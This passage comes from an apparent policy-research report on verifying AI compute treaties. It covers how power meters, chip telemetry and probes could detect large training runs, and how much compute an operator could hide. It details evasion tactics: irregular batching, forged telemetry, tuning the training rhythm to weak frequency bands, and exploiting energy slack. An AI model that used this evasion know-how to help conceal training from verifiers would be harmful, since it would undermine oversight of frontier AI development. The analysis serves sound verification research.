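Current products don't provide all of this. NVIDIA offers optional software, installed by the customer, for monitoring large numbers of accelerators. Its chips also have a confidential-computing mode that isolates work from the host computer. According to Monfared and colleagues, researchers have broken this isolation at low cost, and NVIDIA does not claim that it resists advanced physical attacks.

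The problem is smaller when a cloud company monitors its own customers. The customer controls only its programs, while the company controls the computer and can read the counters directly. Telemetry could therefore help a government that relies on cloud companies to report large training runs. It would be much less useful against a company or state that owns the chips and wants to cheat.

Power readings can be inaccurate even when no one has tampered with them. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) compared the built-in power sensors with an external meter and found errors of about 5% in either direction. On the A100 and H100, the sensors measured power during only 25% of the running time, so they could miss large changes during the rest.

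An outside probe doesn't rely on the operator's software, so the operator can change its readings only by changing the current the chip draws. But the verifier has to get inside the server, attach the probe and stop anyone from interfering with it. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures. Secure telemetry, by contrast, might require replacing existing chips.

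The amount of data would also be a problem at full speed. With two bytes per reading, 100,000 probes at 10 MHz would produce about 2 terabytes a second. At 38,000 readings a second each, they would produce about 8 gigabytes a second. Operators might also accept slower readings more easily, since Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used such physical measurements to recover a model's design and even its parameters.

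Chip telemetry and wall-socket metering could be used to check each other. Rahman and Tajdari compared the two on one desktop computer. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the wall meter read 68–80 W more than the chip reported, because the rest of the computer also uses power. Under four types of disguise, the gap grew to 180–230 W, because the disguises also made the main processor work hard, and the chip's telemetry did not include that load.

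Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a funding proposal for a follow-up to the telemetry study, acknowledges that an evader could forge the telemetry readings. It proposes tests with current, magnetic, heat and sound sensors instead.

### From one chip to a cluster

Large runs may be easier to recognize. On servers with up to eight accelerators, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips. They attribute this to the regular exchange of data between chips, which is hard to hide. But each of their experiments ran on a single server, while a frontier run connects thousands. Developers can also divide the optimizer update among many chips, which could make it shorter on each one.

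A verifier might not need a probe on every chip, because the chips in a synchronized run repeat much the same cycle. If a hidden run used a tenth of a site's accelerators, 50 randomly placed probes would have a 99.5% chance of landing on at least one of them. But if each probe had the telemetry classifier's 3.06% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, at least one of the 50 would raise a false alarm in almost 80% of recordings. The operator could also keep hidden work off any chip with a visible probe, so the verifier would need to be able to move probes without warning.

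A correct result for one chip can still be misleading about the site. A small, permitted fine-tuning job and one chip's share of a 10^26 FLOP run both count as training, and the sensor does not show how many other chips are working on the same job. The opposite mistake can occur in reinforcement learning, where a sensor on a chip that only generates answers would correctly identify inference even though the job as a whole is training a model.

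Kimpson and colleagues doubt that verifiers will often get this close to the chips. They expect verifiers to use meters on a rack or on the electricity supply to a whole facility, taking about ten readings a second, a million times fewer than Gargiulo and Kulp's probe takes.

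## Can one meter on a site's supply detect training?

In simulations, a meter on a data centre's supply can reveal a large training run at a site that claims to be serving users. Kimpson and colleagues tested this with readings generated by a mathematical model. With a 1% false-alarm rate, their software caught at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings when the operator didn't try to hide them. The best disguise they found hid 73% of five-minute windows, but the software still caught 87% of the disguised runs from a day of readings. By early December 2026, nobody had published a test on a real cluster.

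### What the verifier has to decide

The operator declares that the site mainly runs inference. If that is true, inference uses 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, four small training runs together use 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs together use the other 5%. If the operator is cheating, one large training run replaces the inference, and the eight smaller jobs continue. The verifier must decide which is happening from the total power alone.

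The software must distinguish the rhythms of the small jobs from those of a large run. But leaving the small jobs out changed detection rates by at most two percentage points.

The training traces came from Ko and Zhu's model, with added drift. Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built a model of it. They represented decode as random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz, whose strength varied over several seconds, and added short bursts at random times to represent prefill.

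The simulated inference is deliberately noisy. Its power use fluctuates as if the whole site were a single server, so fluctuations don't average out across servers. Within the frequencies that matter, it fluctuates more than training does, but its fluctuations are spread across those frequencies, while training's are concentrated around one.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

A spectrum shows how strongly a signal fluctuates at each frequency. A perfectly regular one-second cycle would appear as a sharp peak at 1 Hz, but the rhythm of a real run drifts. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that researchers use in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes. It has five steps:

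1. Cut the five-minute trace into 16-second frames, each overlapping the next by half. This gives 36 frames.
2. Calculate the spectrum of each frame from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, in 23 bins that are each 0.0625 Hz wide.
3. Measure how far each bin stands out from the typical bin in the same frame.
4. Find the path through the frames, with one bin per frame, that stays on the strongest bins without jumping around.
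5. Flag the trace if the path's score is above a threshold.

The third step calculates the contrast of bin *k* in frame *j*:

L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln M(j)

Here S(k, j) is the fluctuation's strength in that bin, and M(j) is the median strength across the frame's bins. Because each frame has its own median, a rise in strength across all the bins does not look like a rhythm.

The score of the whole trace is

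V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

where N is the number of frames and k_j is the bin that the path occupies in frame *j*. The first sum adds up the contrast along the path. The second counts how many bins the path moves between frames, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, is the penalty for each bin. A path can follow a rhythm that shifts by about one bin every eight seconds, if the rhythm is strong enough to outweigh the penalty.

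There are 23^36 possible paths, or about 10^49, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one with about 18,500 comparisons. It works through the frames in order and keeps only the best path into each bin, because extending a worse path into the same bin can never give a better result.

Inference also produces a best path, but the path just links random fluctuations. In one example, that path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91. A score of 0.91 means that, after penalties, the fluctuations along the path are typically about 2.5 times as strong as the median.

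The researchers compared this tracker with a matched filter, a standard test based on the highest peak in a spectrum built from 51-second segments. Long segments make a steady rhythm stand out more, but a drifting rhythm spreads across several frequencies, which lowers its peak.

| Typical drift of the rhythm | Matched filter's detection rate | Tracker's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 100% |
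| 0.1 Hz | 59% | 100% |
| 0.4 Hz | 23% | 100% |
| 1.5 Hz | not reported | 96% |

Even the 0.1 Hz row matters in practice, because a 0.1 Hz change is about 10% for a one-second cycle, and hardware faults can slow a real run by more than that. Another standard test never detected more than 3% of runs. It needs an almost perfectly regular signal, and ordinary timing errors between iterations were enough to make it fail.

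Kimpson and colleagues also built a benchmark test that used the average spectra of simulated training and inference, and it detected every run. The tracker did not use those spectra, but its detection rate was within four percentage points of the benchmark's at every level of drift.

### How good the meter has to be

The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second and was no better than chance at one reading every two seconds.

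Averaging each reading over a long period is just as damaging. If the averaging period and the training cycle both last one second, every reading covers one complete cycle, so the readings are nearly the same. Detection fell to 32% in that case, even with 20 readings a second, compared with 94% with half-second averaging.

The minimum of two readings a second depends on the simulated meter not filtering out fast changes. At that rate, a rhythm faster than 1 Hz shows up as a false, slower one, which the tracker can follow instead. Many real instruments filter out such fast changes to prevent this. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range, so that is a safer minimum.

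The wiring and power equipment between the chips and the meter can also weaken the signal. When the researchers simulated equipment that removed 90–100% of the fluctuation around 1.0–1.2 Hz, detection fell to 45–63%, but removing half the fluctuation made almost no difference.

### What hiding costs

The researchers then tried eight ways of disguising the training run, at 46 settings in total. They assumed the operator knew exactly how the detector worked. The table gives the highest share of five-minute windows that each disguise hid from the tracker.

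| What the operator does | Windows hidden | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adds random pauses between iterations | 24% | 159% more time |
| Makes the rhythm drift on purpose | 3% | up to several times as much time |
| Fills the dips with extra work | 0% | measured only in combination with pauses |
| Shifts the timing of iterations at random | 0% | not measured |
| Moves the rhythm towards the edge of the search range | 0% | not measured |
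| Makes the changes in power more gradual | 0% | not measured |
| Reduces the run's share of the site's power | 0% | not measured |
| Varies the work in each iteration, first version | 55% | no extra time per unit of data, but 267% more data |
| Varies the work in each iteration, second version | 73% | as above, but 93% more data |

The result for reducing the run's share is only partly reassuring, because the freed power went to other training and fine-tuning jobs, whose power use has its own rhythms. The test does not show what would happen if the operator mixed a small share of training with a large share of inference.

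Varying the number of batches between model updates was the only effective way to disguise training. An ordinary run in this test processes eight small batches of data before each update. To disguise a run, the operator processes a few batches before one update and many before the next, which makes the cycle irregular without leaving the chips idle. The first version of this method hid 88% of windows from fixed-frequency tests.

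The disguise makes learning less efficient, because very large updates waste data. In the standard model that Kimpson and colleagues use, an update based on B batches achieves B / (B + B_noise) of the most progress a single update could make. B_noise depends on the model and the data, and was about 14 in their experiment. At that value, an update based on 64 batches uses eight times as much data as one based on eight, but makes only about 2.3 times as much progress.

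To measure the loss, they trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens. With the second version of the disguise, the model needed 93% more data, and therefore 93% more computing, to perform as well as it did in an ordinary run. Adjusting the training settings reduced this to 81%. If the 93% applied at full scale, a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take 56 days instead of 29, giving the verifier 27 more days to notice it.

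It is uncertain whether this applies to frontier models, which have thousands of times more parameters. Under the formula, the penalty also depends on B_noise. For the first version of the disguise, the predicted penalty falls from 184% when B_noise is 8 to 53% when it is 128. A developer whose batches are small compared with B_noise would therefore face a smaller penalty for hiding its training.

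### Combining a day of readings

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so at a 1% false-alarm rate per window, a site with no disguised training run would set off about three alarms a day. A disguised run might set off only a few more. The verifier therefore needs a way to combine many weak results into one decision.

Kimpson and colleagues first compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows that contain no large training run. The share that score at least as high is the window's p-value, written *p*. (The calculation adds one to both counts so that *p* is never zero.) They convert it into a number called an e-value:

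e = 1 / (2√p)

The verifier multiplies the e-values as the windows come in and raises an alarm if the product ever exceeds 1,000. A window that scores higher than 99% of the honest ones has a *p* of 0.01 and multiplies the product by five, so five such windows in a row would trigger an alarm. An unremarkable window with a *p* of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. The highest possible e-value is about 35, so two windows with that value are enough to trigger an alarm.

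If the site is honest, the average e-value is 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the product ever exceeds 1,000 to at most 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated honest days, the method raised three false alarms (0.15%), which is consistent with that limit.

| Observation time | Runs caught, first version of the disguise | Runs caught, second version |
|---|---|---|
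| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 3 hours | 95% | not reported |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

More days of monitoring would not have caught most of the 13% of runs that escaped detection, because the e-values for 25 of the 200 runs showed no tendency to grow. Whether a run escaped also depended heavily on its rhythm. The second version of the disguise worked best at about 0.9–1.3 cycles a second, where the tracker flagged only 1–7% of windows.

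An operator who knew this could choose a rhythm in that range. The simulation picked rhythms at random from 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, so about 80 of the 200 runs would have fallen there. If all the runs that escaped detection were among those 80, an operator who chose that range would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of going undetected through the first day, and a better chance with more careful tuning. The 87% figure is therefore too optimistic for a well-informed operator.

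The test also started its count when the training run began. At an honest site, the product usually shrinks by almost a fifth with every window, and after a day it would typically be around 10^−24. A run that began at that point would have to reverse that whole decline before it could trigger an alarm, which would take at least an hour and a half for obvious training and far longer for a disguised run. The verifier could restart the count every day, but each restart adds a 0.1% risk of a false alarm, which works out to about one false alarm every three years at a single site.

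The guarantee also assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. At a real site, a harmless job with a regular rhythm might run for weeks and raise the score of every window.

### Harmless work with the same rhythm

The tracker detects a regular cycle in power use, and training is only one possible cause. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five others:

- a program that carries out every step of training but discards each update
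- a program that calculates gradients but never updates the model
- a non-AI program with a similar cycle
- a power controller that switches repeatedly between two levels
- inference in which requests arrive in regular waves.

Three classifiers had each separated simulated training from ordinary inference perfectly, but for each of these five loads, all three labeled at least 97% of traces as training. The loads were designed to resemble training, so the result does not show how often real sites would produce them.

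Someone hiding a training run has no reason to run the first two, but the others could cause false alarms at sites that aren't hiding one. On a real A100 accelerator, the researchers found that the chip's own power management produced a rhythm of 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. This should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on separate chips are not synchronized. Batch inference, or a group of servers that only handles prefill, might be a more serious problem because it can repeat the same work in a regular cycle.

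Better analysis of the same readings cannot solve this, because any detector will flag two programs equally often if they produce the same pattern of power use. Even Gargiulo and Kulp's much faster probe could not identify the program that discards its updates, because that program still calculates them.

Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of known interference and ignore signals that match. A verifier could make a similar list for each site after inspecting its equipment. But an operator who saw the list could adjust the training run so that its power use varied at one of the ignored frequencies.

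### How the simulation compares with real sites

The best evidence from a real site is the year-long record from the utility Dominion, taken at 30 readings a second, much faster than the tracker needs. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) traces the record's rhythm to a data centre rated at 100 MW. A second Dominion paper, *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026), identifies the site as an AI training load.

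The swings measured 10–15 MW in July 2025. Their frequency changed continuously in December 2024 but was steady in later months. Both findings support the basic approach.

The frequencies are less encouraging. The site's main rhythm was 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and 0.4 Hz for part of 2025, both within the tracker's range of 0.3–1.7 Hz. But the most common rhythm was 0.2 Hz, or one cycle every five seconds, which is below that range. The tracker might still detect the weaker fluctuations that this rhythm produces at multiples of 0.2 Hz, such as 0.4 and 0.6 Hz. Searching lower frequencies directly would require longer frames, because a 16-second frame covers only about three cycles at 0.2 Hz.

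The second paper also describes software that detects changes in a site's behaviour by comparing the spectra of successive one-minute frames. In a three-hour recording of the training site, the software found the start and end of all five bursts of fast activity and detected no false changes in the quiet periods. This could tell a verifier when a new job might have started, but the researchers did not compare training with inference.

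Voltage readings near another data centre also picked up an electric arc furnace in the area. A verifier would therefore do better to measure the current or power going into the site than the voltage on the local grid.

The weakest part of the simulation is probably its model of inference. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that inference has no fixed rhythm and did not check this against real traces. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), a briefing for the data-centre industry, likewise reports that inference does not create the repeated fluctuations that training does. However, Wang and colleagues found a regular cycle in one inference test, about as long as a single request. Such a cycle would fall inside the tracker's range if requests took between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, so a site that ran only inference might look like a training site if it processed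 many short requests in step.

A real verifier would also have to set the alarm threshold using readings from the site itself, taken when no large training run was under way. Collecting 5,000 five-minute windows takes 17 days, and the operator could secretly train during that time, a weakness Kimpson also found in his later single-chip test. Suppose 2% of the windows, or about eight hours, contained undisguised training. A threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate would then fall in the middle of the training scores, and the tracker would miss about half of all training windows. The day-long test would be less affected, because each undisguised training window would still multiply the product by at least 3.5.

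This lack of real data affects the whole field. Cheerla and Yogarathnam found that almost all research on power oscillations from data centres uses artificial load profiles or ones derived from the computers' own telemetry. Kimpson and colleagues did not have the equipment to measure a real cluster with an external meter, but plan to do so. A single chip is a poor substitute because it does not pause to wait for other chips. On their A100, the training rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4%, compared with the 30% dips in the simulation.

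The tracker looks for synchronized runs, so it could miss reinforcement learning systems such as those described in *ReFlow*. Kimpson and colleagues also excluded batteries large enough to flatten the rhythm completely from their study.

Finally, a treaty might allow fine-tuning or training runs below a compute threshold. The tracker would flag those runs too, and could not distinguish them from forbidden ones.

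## Can a meter show how much computing was done?

A power meter can give a fair estimate of how much computing an honest operator did, but it puts only a weak limit on how much a dishonest one could hide. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues tested this on NVIDIA's A100, the model before the H100. They hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while using about as much energy as an honest run. By their formula, a verifier who knew the energy use and the declared work could not rule out hidden work of up to 116%.

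### From energy back to operations

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues expected that a reasonably accurate measurement of the energy reaching a data centre would give a reasonable estimate of the FLOPs performed there. They compared this to how economists use electricity consumption to check China's reported growth. They warned that such a coarse measurement might reveal only large violations, and said that converting energy use into FLOPs needed more research.

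*Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021), the paper they cited for the conversion, goes the other way, from operations to energy. It calculates the energy for one answer by dividing the number of operations a model needs by the number a typical chip performs per joule. It notes that energy follows the number of operations closely for models of similar design, but less closely across different designs. This matters more for a verifier enforcing a threshold of 10^26 FLOP than for a study of trends over many years.

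If the operator is honest, power use correlates with the amount of computing. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) measured almost 3,000 training runs on six accelerator models and predicted power from utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training. One straight-line formula per chip model gave an average error of about 10%. Using a separate formula for each number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1%, no more than the difference between repeated runs.

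A verifier has to estimate computing from power, which magnifies errors in the power figure. On the A100, each extra percentage point of utilization added about 4.5 W, so a 10% error on a 300 W reading would shift the utilization estimate by nearly seven percentage points. That is a large error because real runs typically reach only 30–40% utilization. The problem is worse on the L4, a small inference chip that drew about 64 W at idle and only about 10 W more at full load. Enskat and Wiesner predicted its power to within 3.5%, or about 2.5 W, which is a quarter of the range between idle and full load.

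Power use tracks computing even less closely when batches are small. When the chips trained on one example at a time instead of 128, utilization fell from 28–44% to below 1.3%, but power fell by only about 40%. The chips spent most of their time moving data rather than calculating.

Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that there was no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computing from outside measurements. One difficulty is that developers often recalculate intermediate results during training instead of storing them. The extra operations use energy, so they affect the meter reading, but they don't train the model any further.

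### Why one reading fits many workloads

Kimpson and colleagues describe a chip's power with a short equation:

P = r × F + P₀

P is the power, F is the number of operations per second and r is the energy each operation uses. P₀ is the overhead, which is the power the chip would draw without computing, for example through leakage current. The verifier measures P and wants to know F, but r and P₀ are also unknown.

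If 220 W of a chip's power goes into computing, the chip performs 100 trillion operations a second at 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, or 200 trillion at 1.10 picojoules. Kimpson and colleagues measured both energy values on the same A100, for the same calculation in the same number format.

The energy per operation depends on how much electric charge the chip has to move:

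r = α × (C / N) × V²

C is the total capacitance of the circuits, or how much charge they hold at a given voltage, and N is the number of operations per clock cycle, so C / N is each operation's share of the circuitry. α is the fraction of that circuitry that switches, and V is the supply voltage. Clock speed does not appear because a faster clock raises the power and the number of operations together, but it matters indirectly because chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster.

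The operator controls all of these quantities, and none of them shows up separately on an outside meter.

| What the operator can change | Highest cost divided by lowest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number format, from 8-bit integers to 32-bit numbers | 13.5 | Longer numbers need more circuitry |
| Data values | 1.88 | Bits that stay the same use little energy |
| Where the data is stored | 1.04 | Fetching data from farther away uses more energy |
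| Voltage | about 1.5 (assumed) | Energy rises with the square of the voltage |

Multiplying the three measured factors gives about 26, close to the 25-fold difference the researchers found between the operation that used the least energy (0.786 pJ) and the one that used the most (19.5 pJ).

Multiplying by zero is still a multiplication, but it can use less electricity, because few of a circuit's transistors switch when it receives zeros repeatedly. The researchers compared zeros with a checkerboard of opposite bit patterns, which makes every input bit flip on every cycle. Ordinary random numbers used about as much electricity as the checkerboard.

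Other experiments also found that a chip's power use depends on the values it multiplies. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews an experiment in which an A100 drew 67% more power for a matrix multiplication with random values than for one of the same size with fixed values. Another experiment found differences of almost 40%. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) attributes such differences less to the values themselves than to how much they change from one row or column to the next.

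The storage factor is small because the test program did a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. It would probably be much larger for a program that spent most of its time reading from memory, as decode does.

The voltage factor is an estimate, because the computing centre did not let the researchers fix the clock speed. They assumed that voltage varies by about 10% either way, which gives a factor of (1.1 / 0.9)², or roughly 1.5. Other measurements confirm that clock speed affects energy use. In *GreenLLM* (2025), an A100 used the least energy for reading prompts at about 1 GHz, well below its maximum of 1.41 GHz. At lower speeds the job took longer and so used more overhead energy, while at higher speeds each operation used more energy. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (Afzal, Li and Panzlaff, 2026) reports similar trade-offs on four chip models,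 including the H100.

### A formula for hidden compute

Kimpson and colleagues use β for the largest amount of hidden compute that the meter cannot rule out. They express it as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed over the same period, in the number format the operator declared. A β of 0.5 means the operator might have hidden up to half the work the machine could have done.

The formula gives the verifier some help, but it assumes that the meter is accurate, that the declared work ran, and that it ran in the declared format. The verifier cannot confirm the last two from meter readings and would have to check them in other ways.

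Energy sets one limit on hidden compute:

1. The verifier calculates the most energy that the declared work could honestly use, with expensive data and high overhead. A total below this raises no alarm.
2. The operator runs the declared work with cheap data and keeps the overhead low, which leaves some energy to spare.
3. The operator spends the spare energy on hidden operations, making each one as cheap as the chip allows.

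The number of hidden operations is therefore at most

[(r_hi − r_lo) × declared operations + spare overhead energy] / r_hidden

where r_hi and r_lo are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden one. Dividing by the machine's capacity turns this into s h + b. The symbol h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The first term, s h, is the energy saved on the declared work, and b is the energy saved on overhead.

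Time sets the other limit, because the hidden work has to fit on the same chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, so at most 1 − h is left. If the hidden work uses a simpler number format, it can run faster by a factor γ. The smaller of the two limits applies:

β(h) = min[ s h + b, (1 − h) γ ]

For 16-bit declared work and 8-bit hidden work on the A100, the values are:

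| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r_hi and r_lo | Highest and lowest energy per declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 pJ |
| r_hidden | Lowest extra energy per hidden operation | 0.51 pJ |
| ΔP₀ | Range of possible overhead power | 41.2 W |
| F_max | Peak 16-bit speed | 312 trillion operations a second |
| s | (r_hi − r_lo) / r_hidden | 2.14 |
| b | ΔP₀ / (r_hidden × F_max) | 0.26 |
| γ | Peak 8-bit speed divided by peak 16-bit speed | 2 |

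If the declared work uses 20% of the chip's capacity, the energy limit is 2.14 × 0.2 + 0.26 = 0.69 and the time limit is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the operator could hide at most 0.69 of a machine's work. If the declared work uses 80%, the energy limit is 1.97 and the time limit is 0.4, so the operator could hide at most 0.4 of a machine's work.

The worst case for the verifier is in between, at h = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16. The operator chooses h, so the verifier can rely only on the limit of 1.16. This limit is above 1 because capacity is stated in 16-bit operations, while the hidden work uses 8-bit operations, which run twice as fast.

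Watching for longer would not reduce β, because the formula already assumes a perfect meter and the uncertainty comes from choices the operator can keep making throughout the run.

### The measurements on the A100

To find the range of r, Kimpson and colleagues timed matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, data values and storage. For the overhead, they measured an idle chip's power draw in five states. It drew as little as 62.9 W before any program had started and as much as 96.2 W just after heavy work. Allowing for a 5% measurement error in each direction widened the gap between these two figures to 41.2 W.

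To measure how much energy hidden work uses, the researchers ran a fixed amount of declared work in ten-second periods and added varying amounts of 8-bit multiplication. Energy use rose almost linearly with the number of added operations, by 0.53 pJ per operation. The formula uses 0.51 pJ, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty. Both figures are below the 0.786 pJ average for the same kind of operation because that average includes power the chip would have drawn even if idle.

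These values favour the operator in several ways. The added operations multiplied zeros, so they computed nothing useful. The formula also uses NVIDIA's published peak speeds, and the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.91 with the speeds the researchers reached. It also assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all use as little energy as possible at the same time, which a real chip might not allow.

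The researchers therefore tested cheating in practice. They compared an honest run on data that takes more energy to process with a run that performed the same declared operations on data that takes less, and filled the spare time with hidden work. The dishonest run hid up to 0.41 of a machine's worth of computing without using enough extra energy to raise an alarm. The formula's limit for the same amount of declared work is 0.72, which is higher than this method achieved, but less than twice as high. The hidden work was 8-bit multiplication rather than a real training run.

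### What extra checks achieve

A verifier who knows more about the work or the chip can lower the limit considerably. In the table, each row keeps the checks and assumptions from the rows above it. The last column applies the single-chip result to 100,000 A100s to show how long it would take to hide 10^26 operations. This estimate is only an illustration, since nobody has extended the formula to a whole site.

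| What the verifier adds | Worst-case β | Time to hide 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 32 days |
| Repeats the declared work on its own chips, and knows the operator's clock speed | 0.34 | 109 days |
| Assumes that hidden work costs as much as real language-model calculations | 0.071 | 17 months |
| Rules out the overhead of a cold, unused chip | 0.059 | 21 months |

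Repeating the declared work with the operator's real data shows how much energy it should use. The operator can then no longer run data that takes little energy to process while the verifier allows for data that takes more. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the two sides' chips differ by only 0.05 pJ per operation. If they differed by 0.2 pJ, β would be about 0.54. Four A100s agreed to within 2–3%, which fits the assumption, but the researchers did not compare different chip models.

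The clock speed is a greater obstacle. Without it, the verifier doesn't know the voltage, so the energy per operation could still differ by a factor of about 1.5. β would then remain around 1, and repeating the work would achieve almost nothing. Kimpson and colleagues suggest three ways to learn the clock speed: secure reports from the chip, a rule that fixes the speed, or an antenna that picks up the chip's emissions. None is ready to use, so the three lower values in the table are estimates of what verifiers might achieve in future.

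The drop to 0.071 comes from an assumption about the operator rather than a new measurement. Multiplying zeros is useless, so the researchers measured an 8-bit version of one layer of a language model, Pythia-6.9B, as it processed text. Each operation used at least 2.53 pJ, about five times as much as with zeros, so the same spare energy could power about a fifth as many operations. But they tested only two versions of this layer. A developer might find useful calculations that use less energy, and has a strong reason to look for them.

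The last step rests on the safer argument that a chip that is busy throughout the period cannot have overhead as low as a chip that has not started any program. This narrows the range of possible overhead from 41.2 W to 31.3 W. Even so, uncertainty about overhead accounts for about 70% of the remaining β of 0.059. If the verifier could measure overhead directly, β would fall to about 0.03.

The verifier could instead assume that any hidden training uses 16-bit numbers. This lowers the first figure from 1.16 to 0.66, or to 0.23 if the verifier also repeats the declared work and knows the clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because they don't think 8-bit integers are a practical way to train a frontier model. It may be less safe on newer chips if developers can train with other 8-bit formats.

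The operator of a very large site could hide a lot of computing even under the lowest figures. If the New Carlisle site had chips as efficient as H100s and the limit of 0.059 applied to them, the operator could hide 10^26 operations in about three weeks. A fixed percentage becomes a weaker safeguard as sites grow, unless the compute threshold rises too.

### From one chip to a data centre

All the measurements came from A100s at one computing centre, with a single version of NVIDIA's driver. The formula should apply to other chips, but the numbers will differ. The measured numbers could be too low even for the A100, because the clock speed stayed within about 3% while the researchers measured r. A real operator could vary it much more, which would widen the range of possible energy use.

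The researchers also read the energy from a counter inside the chip. An outside meter would include power lost in conversion and cooling, which would increase the uncertainty about overhead. Afzal and colleagues found that parts such as fans, storage and network equipment used about 27% of server power on one cluster. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier would have to estimate and subtract the power used by all such equipment, which would add further errors.

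Scher and Thiergart expect difficulties at sites that combine older, less efficient chips with newer ones, or AI chips with other kinds. By EPRI's figures, for example, B200s could perform 62% more operations than H100s with the same energy.

Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the formula to a whole site. The operator could spread the declared work across chips and number formats in many ways, and each would leave different amounts of time and energy for hidden work. They say it is an open question how to account for this.

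### What a meter can still establish

A low reading is more informative than a high one because it can rule out a large training run. At the clock speeds tested, the most efficient 16-bit operation on the A100 used 1.10 pJ, so 10^26 of them would take at least 31 GWh for the chips alone. If a site with only A100s had used 10 GWh, a verifier could be confident that no run of that size had taken place there. This minimum is lower for more efficient chips, so the verifier needs to know which chips the site has.

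Baker and colleagues also suggest a method that does not convert energy into operations. Meters on the servers would show how many hours the chips were active. The verifier would then calculate how many of those hours the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

It is difficult to choose what utilization to assume. If the verifier assumes 50% but an honest operator manages only 30%, the declared work would account for only 60% of the hours used, and the other 40% would look like hidden compute. If the verifier assumes 30% but the operator secretly reaches 50%, the declared work takes only 60% of the hours it appears to need, leaving 40% for hidden work. Baker and colleagues would set the assumption high and help less efficient operators reach it, possibly with compensation.

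Another proposal uses energy readings to produce a list of possible computations instead of a single number of operations. For example, the same reading might correspond to one number of operations if the chip was training a model and another if it was answering users. The operator would have to produce the results of one of the listed computations. But the operator could pick whichever one involved the fewest operations on each machine, so the verifier would need a rule against this.

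### How much and what kind

The weakness of the energy limit is consistent with the finding that a site meter can detect training by its rhythm. The tracker uses only the rhythm and ignores the total energy over a period, which is all that β depends on.

If a site is allowed to run only inference, the rhythm of a large training run in its electricity use could be enough to show a violation. Where a rule allows smaller training runs, the verifier also needs to know the run's size. In their paper on the tracker, Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that this would require measuring total energy, which sets only a weak limit on how much computing was done if the operator is trying to cheat.

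The two methods could still support each other, since a hidden training run might stay within the energy limit but produce a visible rhythm. However, a run small enough to fit within the lower energy limits would share the site with a large amount of inference, a case the simulations did not cover.

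## Can batteries, mixed workloads or on-site generation hide the load?

Batteries, mixed workloads and on-site generation can each hide a large training run from some observers but not from others. Batteries can remove most of the rhythm of a run's power use from a site meter's readings, but the rhythm then appears in the power flowing in and out of the batteries. Other work at the same site hides a run's energy use more easily than its rhythm. On-site generation keeps a load out of a utility's records, but it makes little difference to a verifier who can meter every supply.

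### Why operators smooth their power

Operators have good reasons to smooth their load, so a smooth power trace is not evidence that they are hiding anything. Choukse and colleagues list the frequencies that worry utilities. Below 1 Hz, a fluctuating load can set off oscillations on long transmission lines. Between about 1 and 2.5 Hz, it can make neighbouring power plants oscillate against each other, and above about 7 Hz it can twist the shafts of turbines. A very large training run could cause bigger swings than a faulty power plant in Florida did in January 2019, when it set off oscillations of about 200 MW that stopped only when the plant shut down.

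*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes limits on power oscillation as a condition for connecting to the grid. The power draw of training fluctuates mostly between 0.2 and 3 Hz, so equipment that meets these limits reduces fluctuations at the same frequencies that Kimpson and colleagues' tracker searches. Smoothing also lowers a site's peak power, which lets the operator run more chips on the same supply.

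### Filling the dips with extra work

One method is to give the chips pointless work whenever training pauses. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this at a 150 MW data centre with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 accelerators. A small program runs constantly on every chip and can by itself make the chip draw nearly 800 W. It times its own instructions and does less work when they slow down, because the slowdown means the training job needs the chip.

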